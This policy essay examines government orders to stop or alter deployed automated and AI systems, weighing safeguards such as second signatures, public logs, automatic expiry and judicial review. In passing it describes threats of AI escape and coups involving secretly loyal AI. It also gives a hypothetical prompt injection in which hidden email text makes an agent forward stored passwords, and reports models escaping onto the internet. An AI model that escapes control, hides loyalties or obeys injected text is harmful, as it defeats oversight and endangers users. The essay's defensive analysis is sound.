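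TiVo sold the first digital video recorder, a box that lets viewers record and pause television. In 2004 it sued EchoStar, a satellite television company, for building the same feature into its receivers, and a Texas jury found that EchoStar had infringed TiVo's patent. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar 30 days to disable the recorder in all but 192,708 of the infringing receivers that customers already had. The receivers regularly checked for new software from EchoStar, so a single update could have switched off millions of recorders used by people who had not been accused of anything.

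EchoStar never sent that update. The order was on hold during the first appeal, and the company then gave its customers redesigned software that kept the recorders working. The trial court held EchoStar in contempt, imposed sanctions of nearly $90 million and required it to get the court's approval before using any future workaround, according to the Federal Circuit's *TiVo, Inc. v. EchoStar Corporation* (2010). In April 2011 the full appeals court upheld the contempt finding for failing to disable the recorders, according to Justia's summary, *TiVo, Inc. v. EchoStar Corp* (2011). Benton's *Appeals Court Affirms That Dish Must Disable DVRs In TiVo Case* quotes an analyst who thought the threat of a shutdown would force a "gun-to-the-head" settlement. EchoStar soon agreed to pay $500 million, and TiVo agreed to have the injunction dissolved, according to IIPI (2011), an intellectual property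 institute that had filed a brief for TiVo.

In this case, a company with good lawyers and angry customers to consider held out for almost five years, which is some reassurance to anyone who fears that a judge can quickly disable devices in a million homes. However, the threat of a shutdown was enough to extract a large payment, and the people who owned or rented the boxes had no say in the deal. A government could use the same threat to get a concession that has little to do with the product.

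Zittrain uses "perfect" enforcement to mean thorough enforcement, in which the device itself prevents the forbidden act and nobody has to catch an offender. One reply to his worries is that thorough enforcement is a benefit when the rule is good. Software that always stops a car for a school bus would be better than a police officer who is only sometimes there. Automatic enforcement may also be fairer, since, as Zittrain himself notes, a traffic camera does not let drivers off because of their race or wealth.

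The reply is right about school buses, but it assumes that the rule is good. Suppose ordinary enforcement prevents a share *e* of violations. Let *g* be the share of rules that are good, *B* the benefit of fully enforcing a good rule and *C* the cost of fully enforcing a bad one. Moving to perfect enforcement changes welfare, per rule, by

*(1 − e) × (gB − (1 − g)C)*

Even if nine in ten rules are good, the change does net harm if a bad rule does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. That seems unlikely for traffic rules, but it has happened often enough with rules about what people may read. Zittrain asks what would have happened to *Ulysses* if censors had been able to destroy every copy, leaving nothing for a later court to unban.

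Good rules can also go wrong when someone turns them into code. The US government once paid for a service to help Iranians get around their government's internet filter. The service tried to block pornography by refusing any site with "ass" in its domain name, which also blocked usembassy.state.gov, a mistake that a person applying the rule would have seen at once.

Imperfect enforcement also shows legislators what people think of a law. Zittrain compares a smoking ban enforced by bar owners with one enforced by smoke detectors wired to a central office. If most owners ignore violations, legislators learn that the ban has little support, whereas the detectors would show only who had smoked. He also worries that the enforcement system will remain after the rule is gone. A less free country can easily copy a system that another country built for sensible purposes, and the next government at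 home can just as easily inherit it.

### The argument from concentrated power

1. Rulers have depended on many people who could refuse.
2. Automated fleets do the work without those people.
3. A few people control the channel that changes the fleets.
4. Officials can send orders through it quickly and in secret.
5. Officials' interests can differ from the public's.

If these hold, a few officials could do things to the public that they previously could not.

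History supports the claim about refusal, with exceptions. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors replaced him and the army went in.

A single leak can expose an abusive order, even though a single refusal rarely stops one. Suppose each person who knows of the order has an independent 1% chance of telling the press. If 500 people have to know, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. If five people have to know, it is 95%. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence one another, but they suggest that automation, by reducing the number of people who have to know, weakens exposure as a check on abuse even more than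 it weakens resistance.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI able to replace soldiers and officials could end that need. It describes three dangers. Leaders could build a workforce of AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that appear to serve the public, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself. Control over updates affects the first two most directly, because whoever can change AI systems that the government already depends on can also change whom those systems obey.

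The danger of concentrating power depends on how much work machines do. Several thousand driverless taxis cannot arrest anybody or occupy a parliament, and police and armies still consist of people. This is also the best answer to the critics for now, since a government that wants taxis off the streets can already send police to stop them or withdraw the companies' permits.

Stopping human taxi drivers takes many people, and the public can see it happen. Thousands of drivers told to stay at home would argue, ignore the order or ring a journalist, and officers at roadblocks would have to explain themselves. Stopping an automated fleet takes an official, a message and a few of the company's night staff. For a stop order, automation mainly reduces the number of people involved and the time they have to object. The government gains more power from orders that alter behaviour, because no licence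 inspector could ever have made every taxi driver in a city avoid the same square. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that systems built on humans are less likely to fail all at the same time. People also tend to misbehave less uniformly than copies of one program.

Peterson tries to put the loss of human friction into an equation. An official who wants to turn an ordinary agency against political opponents has to persuade many officers to bend the rules and write consistent excuses. If the agency uses AI to check decisions against fixed criteria, the official can keep rewording an abusive decision until it passes. Peterson gives the chance that a hostile new government finds at least one abuse that passes as

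*p = 1 − e<sup>−(m + kxs)</sup>*

where *x* is how widely the agency uses the system, *s* is how standardised the criteria are, *k* is how easily insiders can exploit them, and *m* is the risk that exists without any of this. If *m* is zero and *kxs* is 0.1, *p* is about 10%. Doubling both the use and the standardisation raises *kxs* to 0.4 and *p* to 33%. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the model cannot tell a government how much danger it is in. It does explain how a compliance layer that protects the public under one government can be useful to the next one. Standard criteria deter flagrant abuse, but they also give insiders a stable target to practise on.

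A few people do control the channel for changing deployed AI systems, but most of them work for companies. Supporters of public control mainly object that if the state cannot order changes, that power stays with unelected executives. Ball and Hackemann point to Elon Musk, who announced that he would "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, after which the chatbot's tone quickly changed. They also cite Grok's claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, which its maker blamed on an unauthorised edit to the system prompt. In both cases, somebody changed what millions of people could read without asking anyone outside the company.

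The objection is a reason to supervise companies, but not to let officials direct the channel. An order to a company leaves the company in control of the channel too, so the public has two controllers to worry about. Companies also provide some of the resistance that automation removes elsewhere. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and Apple withdrew a feature from Britain rather than weaken it. Such refusals are less dependable than those of a crowd, since a government can threaten one company's contracts or permits more easily than it can threaten thousands of drivers.

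*Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that control is not always a fixed quantity that one side gains and the other loses. A government and its people could both lose it, for instance to an AI system that nobody can stop. Someone who thinks this is likely has a good reason to accept a government power to stop AI systems, even if the same power would look excessive for driverless taxis.

How secret an order can be depends on what it does. A stop order is almost impossible to hide, but an order to lower a filter's threshold or change one person's device is easy to hide. Zittrain describes how the FBI had a carmaker's emergency-call system reprogrammed so that agents could listen to conversations inside a vehicle. The public knows about it only because the manufacturer objected. Speed is harder to condemn than secrecy. Firefighters need a street cleared in minutes, and *Law at the Speed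 of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act faster than a commander can intervene. A slow stop order would be useless against such a system.

Officials' interests can differ from the public's, as they did over the Ferguson airspace closure. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that governments adopted several surveillance systems, including number-plate readers and vans with live facial recognition, in the name of public safety or efficiency. It warns that authoritarian practices can grow inside democratic institutions, with private companies taking part. But officials' interests can differ from the public's in the use of any government power, including the power to recall cars. This is a strong objection only where abuse is fairly likely or very hard to reverse. Abuse of most recalls is neither, but even a small chance of abuse is serious when the power is over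 elections, the press or the courts, because the public relies on them to correct its government.

### Machines that refuse

If the chain of command is losing people who could refuse orders, one response is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful ones. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings obey their superiors only within the law. It calls the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever its boss is unlikely to face consequences.

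They illustrate the danger with a prison warden who punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which costs the prisoner his sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If the warden were an AI agent, he could not sue it because it is not a "person" under the civil rights statute, the staff it deceived would not be liable, and the state might be immune. They propose giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights, and barring agents that do not reliably follow the law from such posts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly want developers and governments to establish that AI systems must not help with a coup.

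Critics object that an AI system's refusal puts its maker's judgement above the law. Thayer made much the same complaint about Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that their agents would follow public law, which has more legitimacy than values chosen by a company. This is a good answer for flagrant crimes. In one of their scenarios, a president's AI agents hack a rival candidate's bus and drive it off a bridge, which anyone can recognise as murder without relying on a company's judgement.

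Law-following AI is a weaker answer where the law is unclear. Within a month, two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. An AI system that had to decide such a question on the spot would be acting on training chosen by its developer. The proposal therefore works best as a duty to refuse a short list of obvious crimes. Even supporters such as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) are cautious, calling it "a plausibly desirable form of AI technology" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into AI systems.

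A refusal is part of an AI system's behaviour, so whoever can change the behaviour can remove the refusal. If a government's AI agents refused its instructions, it could order their maker to send a new version. Companies may also exempt their most powerful customers in advance from the rules that lead to refusals. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's published principles for Claude tell it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compare this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Those principles do not govern the version that the military uses.

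An AI agent that only followed the law would also differ somewhat from human refusers. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that American missiles were on their way. His instructions were to pass on what the system showed, but he correctly reported a false alarm because an attack with so few missiles made no sense to him. An agent that strictly followed its legal duties might have passed the warning on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can allow this kind of disobedience, and whether anyone should build weapons too dangerous to allow it.

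An AI system's refusal protects the public mainly against orders to do something, such as attack a crowd or forge a doctor's note. It gives little protection against an order to stop, because doing nothing is what the official wants.

### A capital without taxis

Suppose a government orders every delivery robot and driverless taxi in its capital to stop on the evening before a disputed election, citing a cyber threat but giving no details. The companies comply within the hour.

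Safety could justify stopping the cars. Hackers may have found a way to control them and plan to drive them into queues at polling stations. Intelligence officers could have learned of the plan from messages that the companies cannot see. Even if the companies knew, they might hesitate to suspend service on one of their busiest days. Stopping the cars would remove the danger at once, and the companies could restart them after engineers had fixed the flaw.

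The weak points are the scale of the order and the claim that it can be undone. Competing companies run different software, so a single flaw would probably not affect every taxi and delivery robot. Cars that stop where they are can block ambulances. Restarting the cars on Wednesday would not restore the votes of people who could not vote on Tuesday.

Some argue that these orders concentrate power because they need fewer people to cooperate. To keep ordinary taxis off the road, the government would have needed thousands of drivers to comply, but here it needed only a handful of duty managers. They had no way to check the threat and strong reasons to avoid being the one who ignored it.

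Stopping the fleet could decide a close election, even if the threat was real and nobody in government had thought about the vote. Suppose the capital has a million voters, 8% of them planned to go to the polls by driverless taxi, and a quarter of those have no other way to get there. That is 20,000 lost votes. If these voters favour the opposition by 60 to 40, perhaps because they live in poorer districts where fewer people own cars, the opposition loses a net 4,000 votes. Hackers might also be able to disrupt the election without tampering with any cars, because a convincing fake threat would get the government to stop the fleet.

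Someone trying to judge the order would want to know:

- when officials learned of the threat, and whether a dated record exists
- which companies' software has the flaw, and whether the order also covers fleets without it
- whether the government's own vehicles, or those of its supporters, can still run
- what the companies found in their own logs, and whether anyone independent has confirmed it
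- why a lower speed, a smaller area or a human on board would not have been enough
- when the order ends, and who can extend it
- whether the election authority and the opposition were told, and when
- which districts depend most on the cars, and whether the government has provided buses
- what happens to a company that refuses

On the night itself, the public could answer only a few of these questions, such as which vehicles are still moving and whether the government is running free buses to the polls, but even those answers help. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the threat is four times as likely to be genuine as to be a pretext. Suppose also that governments provide the buses in half of genuine cases and a tenth of pretexts. Seeing buses then raises the odds that the threat is genuine from 4 to 1 to 20 to 1, or about 95%. If the observer instead sees that the ruling party's own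 hired fleet is still running, which might happen in 5% of genuine cases and 50% of pretexts, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, or about 29%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a step that is easy for an honest government to take can be better evidence than a long statement about national security.

Law-following cars would be little help, because an emergency order to stop is probably lawful on its face. A taxi programmed to keep driving when the government's motives seemed doubtful would be dangerous if the threat were real. Law-following cars could, however, refuse an order to block the roads around the election commission.

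### What moves an order from one side to the other

| Feature | Closer to protecting the public | Closer to concentrating power |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A stated fault that outsiders can check | A threat that officials never describe, even afterwards |
| Who would be harmed without it | Users or bystanders | Officials, through criticism or defeat |
| Reach | Systems that have the fault | Systems that do not, with exceptions for allies |
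| End | A date, or a test that the maker can pass | Whenever officials decide |
| Author of the change | The maker's engineers | Officials, through their own connection |
| Visibility | Users can see that something changed and learn why | Users cannot tell that anything changed |
| Side effects | Inconvenience spread over many people | A loss to voters, journalists, opponents or courts |
| Refusal | The company can contest the order without reprisal | The company loses its contracts or permits if it objects |

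A real emergency can produce several entries in the right-hand column. Officials may have to keep a flaw secret until engineers fix it, and may stop too many systems because they do not yet know which ones are affected. The June order against Anthropic's models was broad and had no end date, but it was far more visible than Britain's notice to Apple. Harm to the public's means of removing a government deserves the most weight, because without them the public cannot correct any of the other mistakes.

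An order that at first serves safety can also come to concentrate power, even if its wording stays the same. Stopping every vehicle in the capital may be reasonable at nine in the evening, when nobody knows how far the intruder has got. Keeping them stopped is much harder to defend at eight the next morning if engineers have traced the flaw to one company's cars and the polls have opened.

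## Safeguards on government orders to deployed systems

An order to stop every driverless taxi in a capital is much less worrying if it expires at midnight and needs a judge's signature as well as a minister's. Kill-switch laws have to settle details like these, and Lisa Klaassen and Frazier think legislators have left them dangerously unclear. They note that after the summer's hacking incidents, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity. Frightened voters may push Congress to create the power to issue such orders before it has worked out the limits.

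Their complaint about vagueness fits the outline of the SAFE AI Act better than it fits H.R. 9917, which specifies who may give an order and after what kind of incident. H.R. 9917 is weaker on what happens after the order, such as when it ends and who can overturn it.

A British proposal, published in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), deals with more of the aftermath. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, sought to add it to a cyber-security bill with eleven co-sponsors, including two Conservatives. It would have allowed regulations giving ministers the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency. MPs debated it on 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal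 Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

The government rejected the idea in September. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026) reports the reason, which is that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. This is a good objection for models that run abroad, as most of those Britons use do, but a weaker one for a system in a British data centre that is attacking British hospitals. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power but argued that foreign governments and suppliers can already switch off services Britain depends on. Boost has a commercial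 interest in this argument because Civo sells a domestic alternative, but the June shutdown supports his point.

### Who may give the order

In June a letter from one cabinet secretary was enough, and in California a single dispatcher can clear an area of driverless cars. When one person can give an order, one mistake or stolen password can stop a fleet. Engineers usually deal with this by requiring signatures from at least *k* of *n* people, say three of five. In the simplest version, the receiving computer stores all five public keys and acts only when it has three valid signatures on the same message.

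A threshold signature does the same with one public key, by splitting the secret key into shares. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to use it. The system picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *f(x) = 7 + 3x*. The three people receive *f(1)* = 10, *f(2)* = 13 and *f(3)* = 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and its value at zero is the key. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it can have any value at zero. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number. Each holder computes part of the signature, so nobody has to reassemble the key.

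Requiring several signatures does not have to make an order harder to send. Suppose an attacker has an independent 1% chance of controlling each key holder, and each holder answers within the hour 90% of the time. If one holder can sign alone, the chance of a false order is 1%, and 10% of needed orders go out late. If three of five holders must sign, the chance of a false order falls to about one in 100,000, and fewer than 1% of needed orders are late. If all five must sign, 41% are late.

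These figures assume that the holders are independent. Five officials in one ministry share a boss, so their signatures protect against a thief but hardly against the minister. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consult two colleagues, but they cannot block the order. The most useful second signer is someone the first signer cannot dismiss, such as the judicial commissioner who approves Britain's secret notices. During an election campaign, the second signer could be the head of the election authority.

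A maker could also protect the update itself by giving an outside auditor one of the keys that a device requires to install it. But a slow auditor would delay every fix, including one for cars that drive past stopped school buses. Requiring the auditor's signature only for government-ordered updates would avoid delaying other fixes, but a device cannot distinguish those updates from others, so the rule would depend on the maker's honesty.

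### On what evidence

In June, officials and Anthropic argued about a fault that no outsider had tested on difficult code. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's article on the order, concludes from the conflicting accounts that no independent technical standard or process exists. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, calls the government's methods opaque and vulnerable to "politics and personality", and proposes an AI security review agency created by statute. Such an agency could build the expertise that officials lacked in June. But an agency that investigated a fault, judged it and ordered the remedy would be reluctant to find its own evidence weak, so the laboratory that tests the fault should be separate from whoever signs the order.

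Whoever reports the fault would give the laboratory the exact requests, the model version, its settings and its answers. The laboratory would then repeat the requests on that model and on other publicly available models. This comparison is essential because the June dispute was about whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new.

A model's answers vary, so one attempt proves little. If a technique works 20% of the time, 10 attempts have an 89% chance of showing it at least once, and 20 attempts have a 99% chance. Showing that a model is safe takes more attempts, because 30 failures in a row are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of nearly 10%. Even so, a prepared laboratory could run hundreds of attempts in an afternoon. The June letter came almost a day after Amazon's call, so there was probably time for such testing.

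Officials can test more quickly if they already have access. In October the British government proposed a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects to how much discretion this would give the government and how little time Parliament had to examine the proposal. She also cites research that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. More inspections might add to those delays, but a government that has tested a model is less likely to shut it down because of a phone call.

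### How much to stop, and how to undo it

H.R. 9917 requires an order to be proportionate to the incident. The British clause would have let a minister close a whole data centre without considering whether stopping one AI system was enough. But a proportionality requirement has little effect if a company can turn off only the entire model, because the least disruptive order available is then a total shutdown. The British clause would have required regular emergency exercises, which would show before a real emergency that a company lacked more limited controls.

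The maker also has to decide in advance what a stopped system does, which engineers call its safe state. A driverless car can pull out of traffic before it stops, so it does not block an ambulance. A hosted service can send requests to an older model, as Anthropic's service does when its new filter blocks something. An AI agent halfway through a task should stop before the next step it cannot undo, such as a payment, and leave a list of the remaining steps for a person to finish.

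Undoing an ordered change takes preparation too. Many devices refuse software with a lower version number than their own, so that a thief can't reinstall an old version with a known security flaw. To restore the old behaviour on these devices, the maker has to put it into a release with a higher number, then test and sign that release. Engineers can prepare it alongside the ordered one, and a regulator can ask to see it.

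Most ordered updates should go out in stages. In an emergency, an update could skip the stages if the official states in writing that the danger cannot wait and the maker states in writing that it can quickly restore the old version. If either statement proves false, it will be clear who made it.

### Who finds out

The most useful technical record is a public log to which the maker can add entries but from which nobody can secretly remove any. Each entry holds the fingerprint of an update. With four entries, the log combines the fingerprints *h<sub>1</sub>* to *h<sub>4</sub>* in pairs and then combines the results into a single root:

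*R = H(H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>) ‖ H(h<sub>3</sub> ‖ h<sub>4</sub>))*

Here *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The log's operator signs *R* and publishes it. To prove that update 3 is in the log, the operator sends *h<sub>4</sub>* and *H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>)* to a device. The device computes *h<sub>3</sub>* from the update it has received, recalculates the root and compares it with the signed one. The proof for a log with a million entries needs only 20 fingerprints. Google's Chrome browser has required evidence of public logging for new website certificates since 2018.

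A dishonest operator could show one log to the public and another to a suspect's phone. Outside witnesses can prevent this by signing a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. The phone then rejects any root without enough witnesses' signatures.

If iPhones in 2016 had accepted only software recorded in a public log, Apple could not have installed the software the FBI wanted on the San Bernardino phone without a public entry. The entry would have shown that Apple had released a particular file at a particular time, but not what the file did, whether it was any good or whether a government had asked for it. A log also does not record omissions, so an order to leave a flaw unfixed would produce no entry. It has to cover configuration files and filter settings as well as code, because data files can also change how a system behaves, as one did in the CrowdStrike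 crash.

Hosted models are harder to log because users never receive the software. A server's chip can sign a record of the software the server started with, and the user's device can compare that record with the log before sending any data. Apple built this check into the servers that run its cloud AI. Most chatbots don't have it, so their users have to trust the company about which version they are using.

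Officials sometimes have good reason to keep an order's details secret for a while, for instance until engineers have fixed a vulnerability. They can still immediately publish a cryptographic hash of the order, *c = H(order ‖ r)*, where *r* is a long random number that prevents anyone from confirming a guess at the text. When officials release the order and *r*, anyone can check that they haven't changed the stated reasons since publishing the hash, though not whether those reasons were true.

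Under H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill, nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from federal and state open-records laws. This protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but the public might never see the incident report that led to a shutdown.

### When it ends, and who reviews it

Exceptions can leave a safeguard with little effect. For example, the British House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a government proposal to let a minister order operators of essential services to modify a supplier's product or stop using it. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate, give reasons, consult the companies and publish a notice. However, the minister could skip the reasons, the consultation or the notice, whichever they judged would harm national security, and could forbid the recipient to mention the order.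 If an order were fully secret, the public might see only an increase in a yearly total.

Ministers can use an urgent procedure to make regulations that decide which organisations the power covers. These regulations lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them, but this does not undo anything already done under them, so an order could remain in force after the regulations lapse.

Clement-Jones proposed letting companies appeal to a tribunal when the government finds them in breach. The tribunal would decide the case on its merits and could substitute its own decision, whereas a court in an ordinary judicial review mainly asks whether the minister acted lawfully and rationally. This difference matters in disputes that are largely about technical facts, like the one in June. An advocate could represent the company in sessions closed to it for security reasons. The appeal would suspend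 a fine but not the order.

If every appeal paused an order, a company could defeat any emergency measure by filing one, but if no appeal does, the order may have its full effect before anyone hears the case. Most of this problem can be avoided by having the order take effect at once and lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The company then does not need to win a pause, because the official must bring evidence to the judge to keep the order in force.

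Sobel's clause promised an operator the right to apply to the High Court, and possibly to receive compensation, if ministers used enforcement powers against a suspected breach of its rules. Oddly, it gave no such express right to an operator that obeyed a shutdown order.

### Orders that remove protections

A government rarely needs a safeguard removed within minutes, and the harm from removing one often cannot be undone, so emergency powers should exclude such orders. H.R. 9917 does not exclude them, because it allows the Secretary to order any proportionate action, which "may include" the listed shutdown measures but is not limited to them. The proposed British power over suppliers' products covers "removing, disabling or modifying" goods, and a minister who thought a product's encryption was the security risk could try to use that power. One sentence in each text could rule out orders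 to weaken security, withhold a fix or drop a refusal. A government that wanted such a change would then have to seek it under a separate law, with a judge's approval in advance.

### Five powers compared

In this table, 2 means a clear safeguard, 1 a partial one and 0 none. The UK column refers to Sobel's clause.

| Question | US vehicle recalls | California geofencing | June 2026 order | H.R. 9917 | UK clause |
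|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need a second signature? | 1: NHTSA decides, but a maker can go to court | 0: one official | 0: one department | 1: the Secretary consults two others | 0: one minister |
| What evidence? | 2: a stated defect, after an investigation | 1: an emergency, but no reason in the message | 0: none published | 1: a defined incident, with some low thresholds | 1: reasonable grounds to believe in a catastrophic risk |
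| How narrow? | 2: the affected vehicles | 1: a stated area of any size | 0: two whole models, worldwide | 2: proportionate to the incident | 0: up to a whole data centre |
| Who is told? | 2: the public, through filings | 0: only the company | 0: only the company | 1: users where practicable; Congress, with no deadline | 2: Parliament, within seven days, with reasons |
| When does it end? | 2: when the maker has fixed the fault | 1: at a stated time, with unlimited extensions | 0: no end date | 0: no end date | 1: no end date, but a set process for restarting |
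| Who reviews it? | 2: a hearing first, then the courts | 0: nobody under the statute | 0: no procedure in the letter | 1: the Secretary, then a court, without a pause | 1: the High Court, in enforcement cases |
| Can it remove protections? | 2: no, it must remedy a defect | 2: no, it covers only where cars drive | 1: not directly, but officials set the terms for lifting it | 1: the text does not rule it out | 1: mainly shutdowns, but enforcement powers are broad |
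| Total | 13 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

The totals weight every row equally, though some rows matter more than others. A high score can also reflect a slow process. Recalls score highest partly because NHTSA can take a year and a half over one, which is tolerable for a rare steering fault but not for a fire.

The evidence cell for the June order matters most. If an independent laboratory had tested whether the bypass gave attackers something other models could not, a positive result would have refuted most of the critics' case, and a negative one would have left officials little reason to act. Either result would also have made it easier to settle the scope of the order.

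H.R. 9917 is fairly careful, except that its orders do not end automatically. A company under an order must persuade the Secretary to lift it or wait for the appeals court, and its customers lose the service in the meantime. Ending orders automatically after a few days would improve the bill more than adding another round of consultation before an order is issued.

California's gap in public notice is the easiest to fix, because publishing each closure would not delay anyone. Journalists could then check whether closures tended to coincide with protests.

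### One order, hour by hour

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells Heron, an AI agent that handles email and bookings for 300 hospitals and thousands of firms. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, a security company tells the government that hidden text in an email can make Heron forward the passwords it holds. Thieves have already used the trick on two firms.

| Time | What happens | Delay before the stop |
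|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Officials read the report and publish its fingerprint | 10 minutes, mostly reading |
| 9:10 | They ask Larkfield what it can switch off, and learn that it can disable outgoing email alone | 15 minutes |
| 9:25 | A minister and an independent regulator sign an order to disable outgoing email for six hours | 10 minutes |
| 9:35 | Larkfield checks both signatures and calls the ministry back on a known number | 5 minutes |
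| 9:40 | Heron stops sending email and saves drafts for staff to send | The stop takes effect |
| 10:00 | Larkfield tells its customers, and the government publishes a notice without describing the trick | None |
| 12:00 | A laboratory gets the trick to work in 9 of 20 attempts, and in none of 20 on Heron's previous version | None |
| 13:00 | A judge hears both sides by video and extends the order to Thursday | None |
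| 14:00 | Larkfield turns email back on for 1% of customers, with a new filter | None |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | The filter has held, so officials lift the order and Larkfield widens the rollout | None |
| Next Tuesday | The government sends legislators a report and publishes the order | None |

The safeguards delayed the stop by 30 minutes. Larkfield could have halved the delay by giving officials a list of its switches in advance. If officials had waited for the laboratory and the judge, the thieves could have continued until after 13:00. The laboratory's work and the judge's review could come after the order because it was narrow and short. If the laboratory had found nothing, the order would have lapsed at 15:40, and hospital staff would have spent six hours sending emails by hand. An order to shut Heron down entirely would have needed more evidence first, because it would have left some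 hospitals unable to book patients.

The laboratory's result also explains why Larkfield did not simply restore the previous version. Even with no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%, which is too high for a system that holds hospital passwords.

### Is procedure too slow?

The strongest objection to all this is that an AI system can do a great deal of damage while officials collect signatures. If a runaway system doubles the number of machines it controls every *T* hours, a delay of *d* hours multiplies that number by

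*2<sup>d/T</sup>*

If the number of machines affected by a threat doubles every six hours, a 30-minute delay means about 6% more machines, and a four-hour delay about 59% more. If it doubles every ten minutes, a 30-minute delay means eight times as many. Officials therefore have time to collect signatures before an order when a threat grows over hours, but not when it grows over minutes.

The known incidents have been much slower. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Half an hour of procedure would have added about 0.5% to that time, and earlier detection would have saved far more time. Colgan and colleagues found that the realistic legal route to cutting the power already runs through the courts, so a second signature would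 hardly be the main delay.

An official's order would probably come too late to stop a system that spreads in minutes, even if no safeguards delayed it. Automatic limits that the maker has built in have a better chance, and safeguards on government orders do not slow them down, because a maker can restrict its own system without anyone's permission.

Officials in a hurry will use a power with fewer safeguards if it is faster. H.R. 9917 does not make its procedure the only route to a shutdown, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter like the one in June, with no defined incident and no petition for reconsideration. To make the safeguards effective, Congress would have to bar the use of export rules to switch off a model already on sale, or attach the same conditions to that use.
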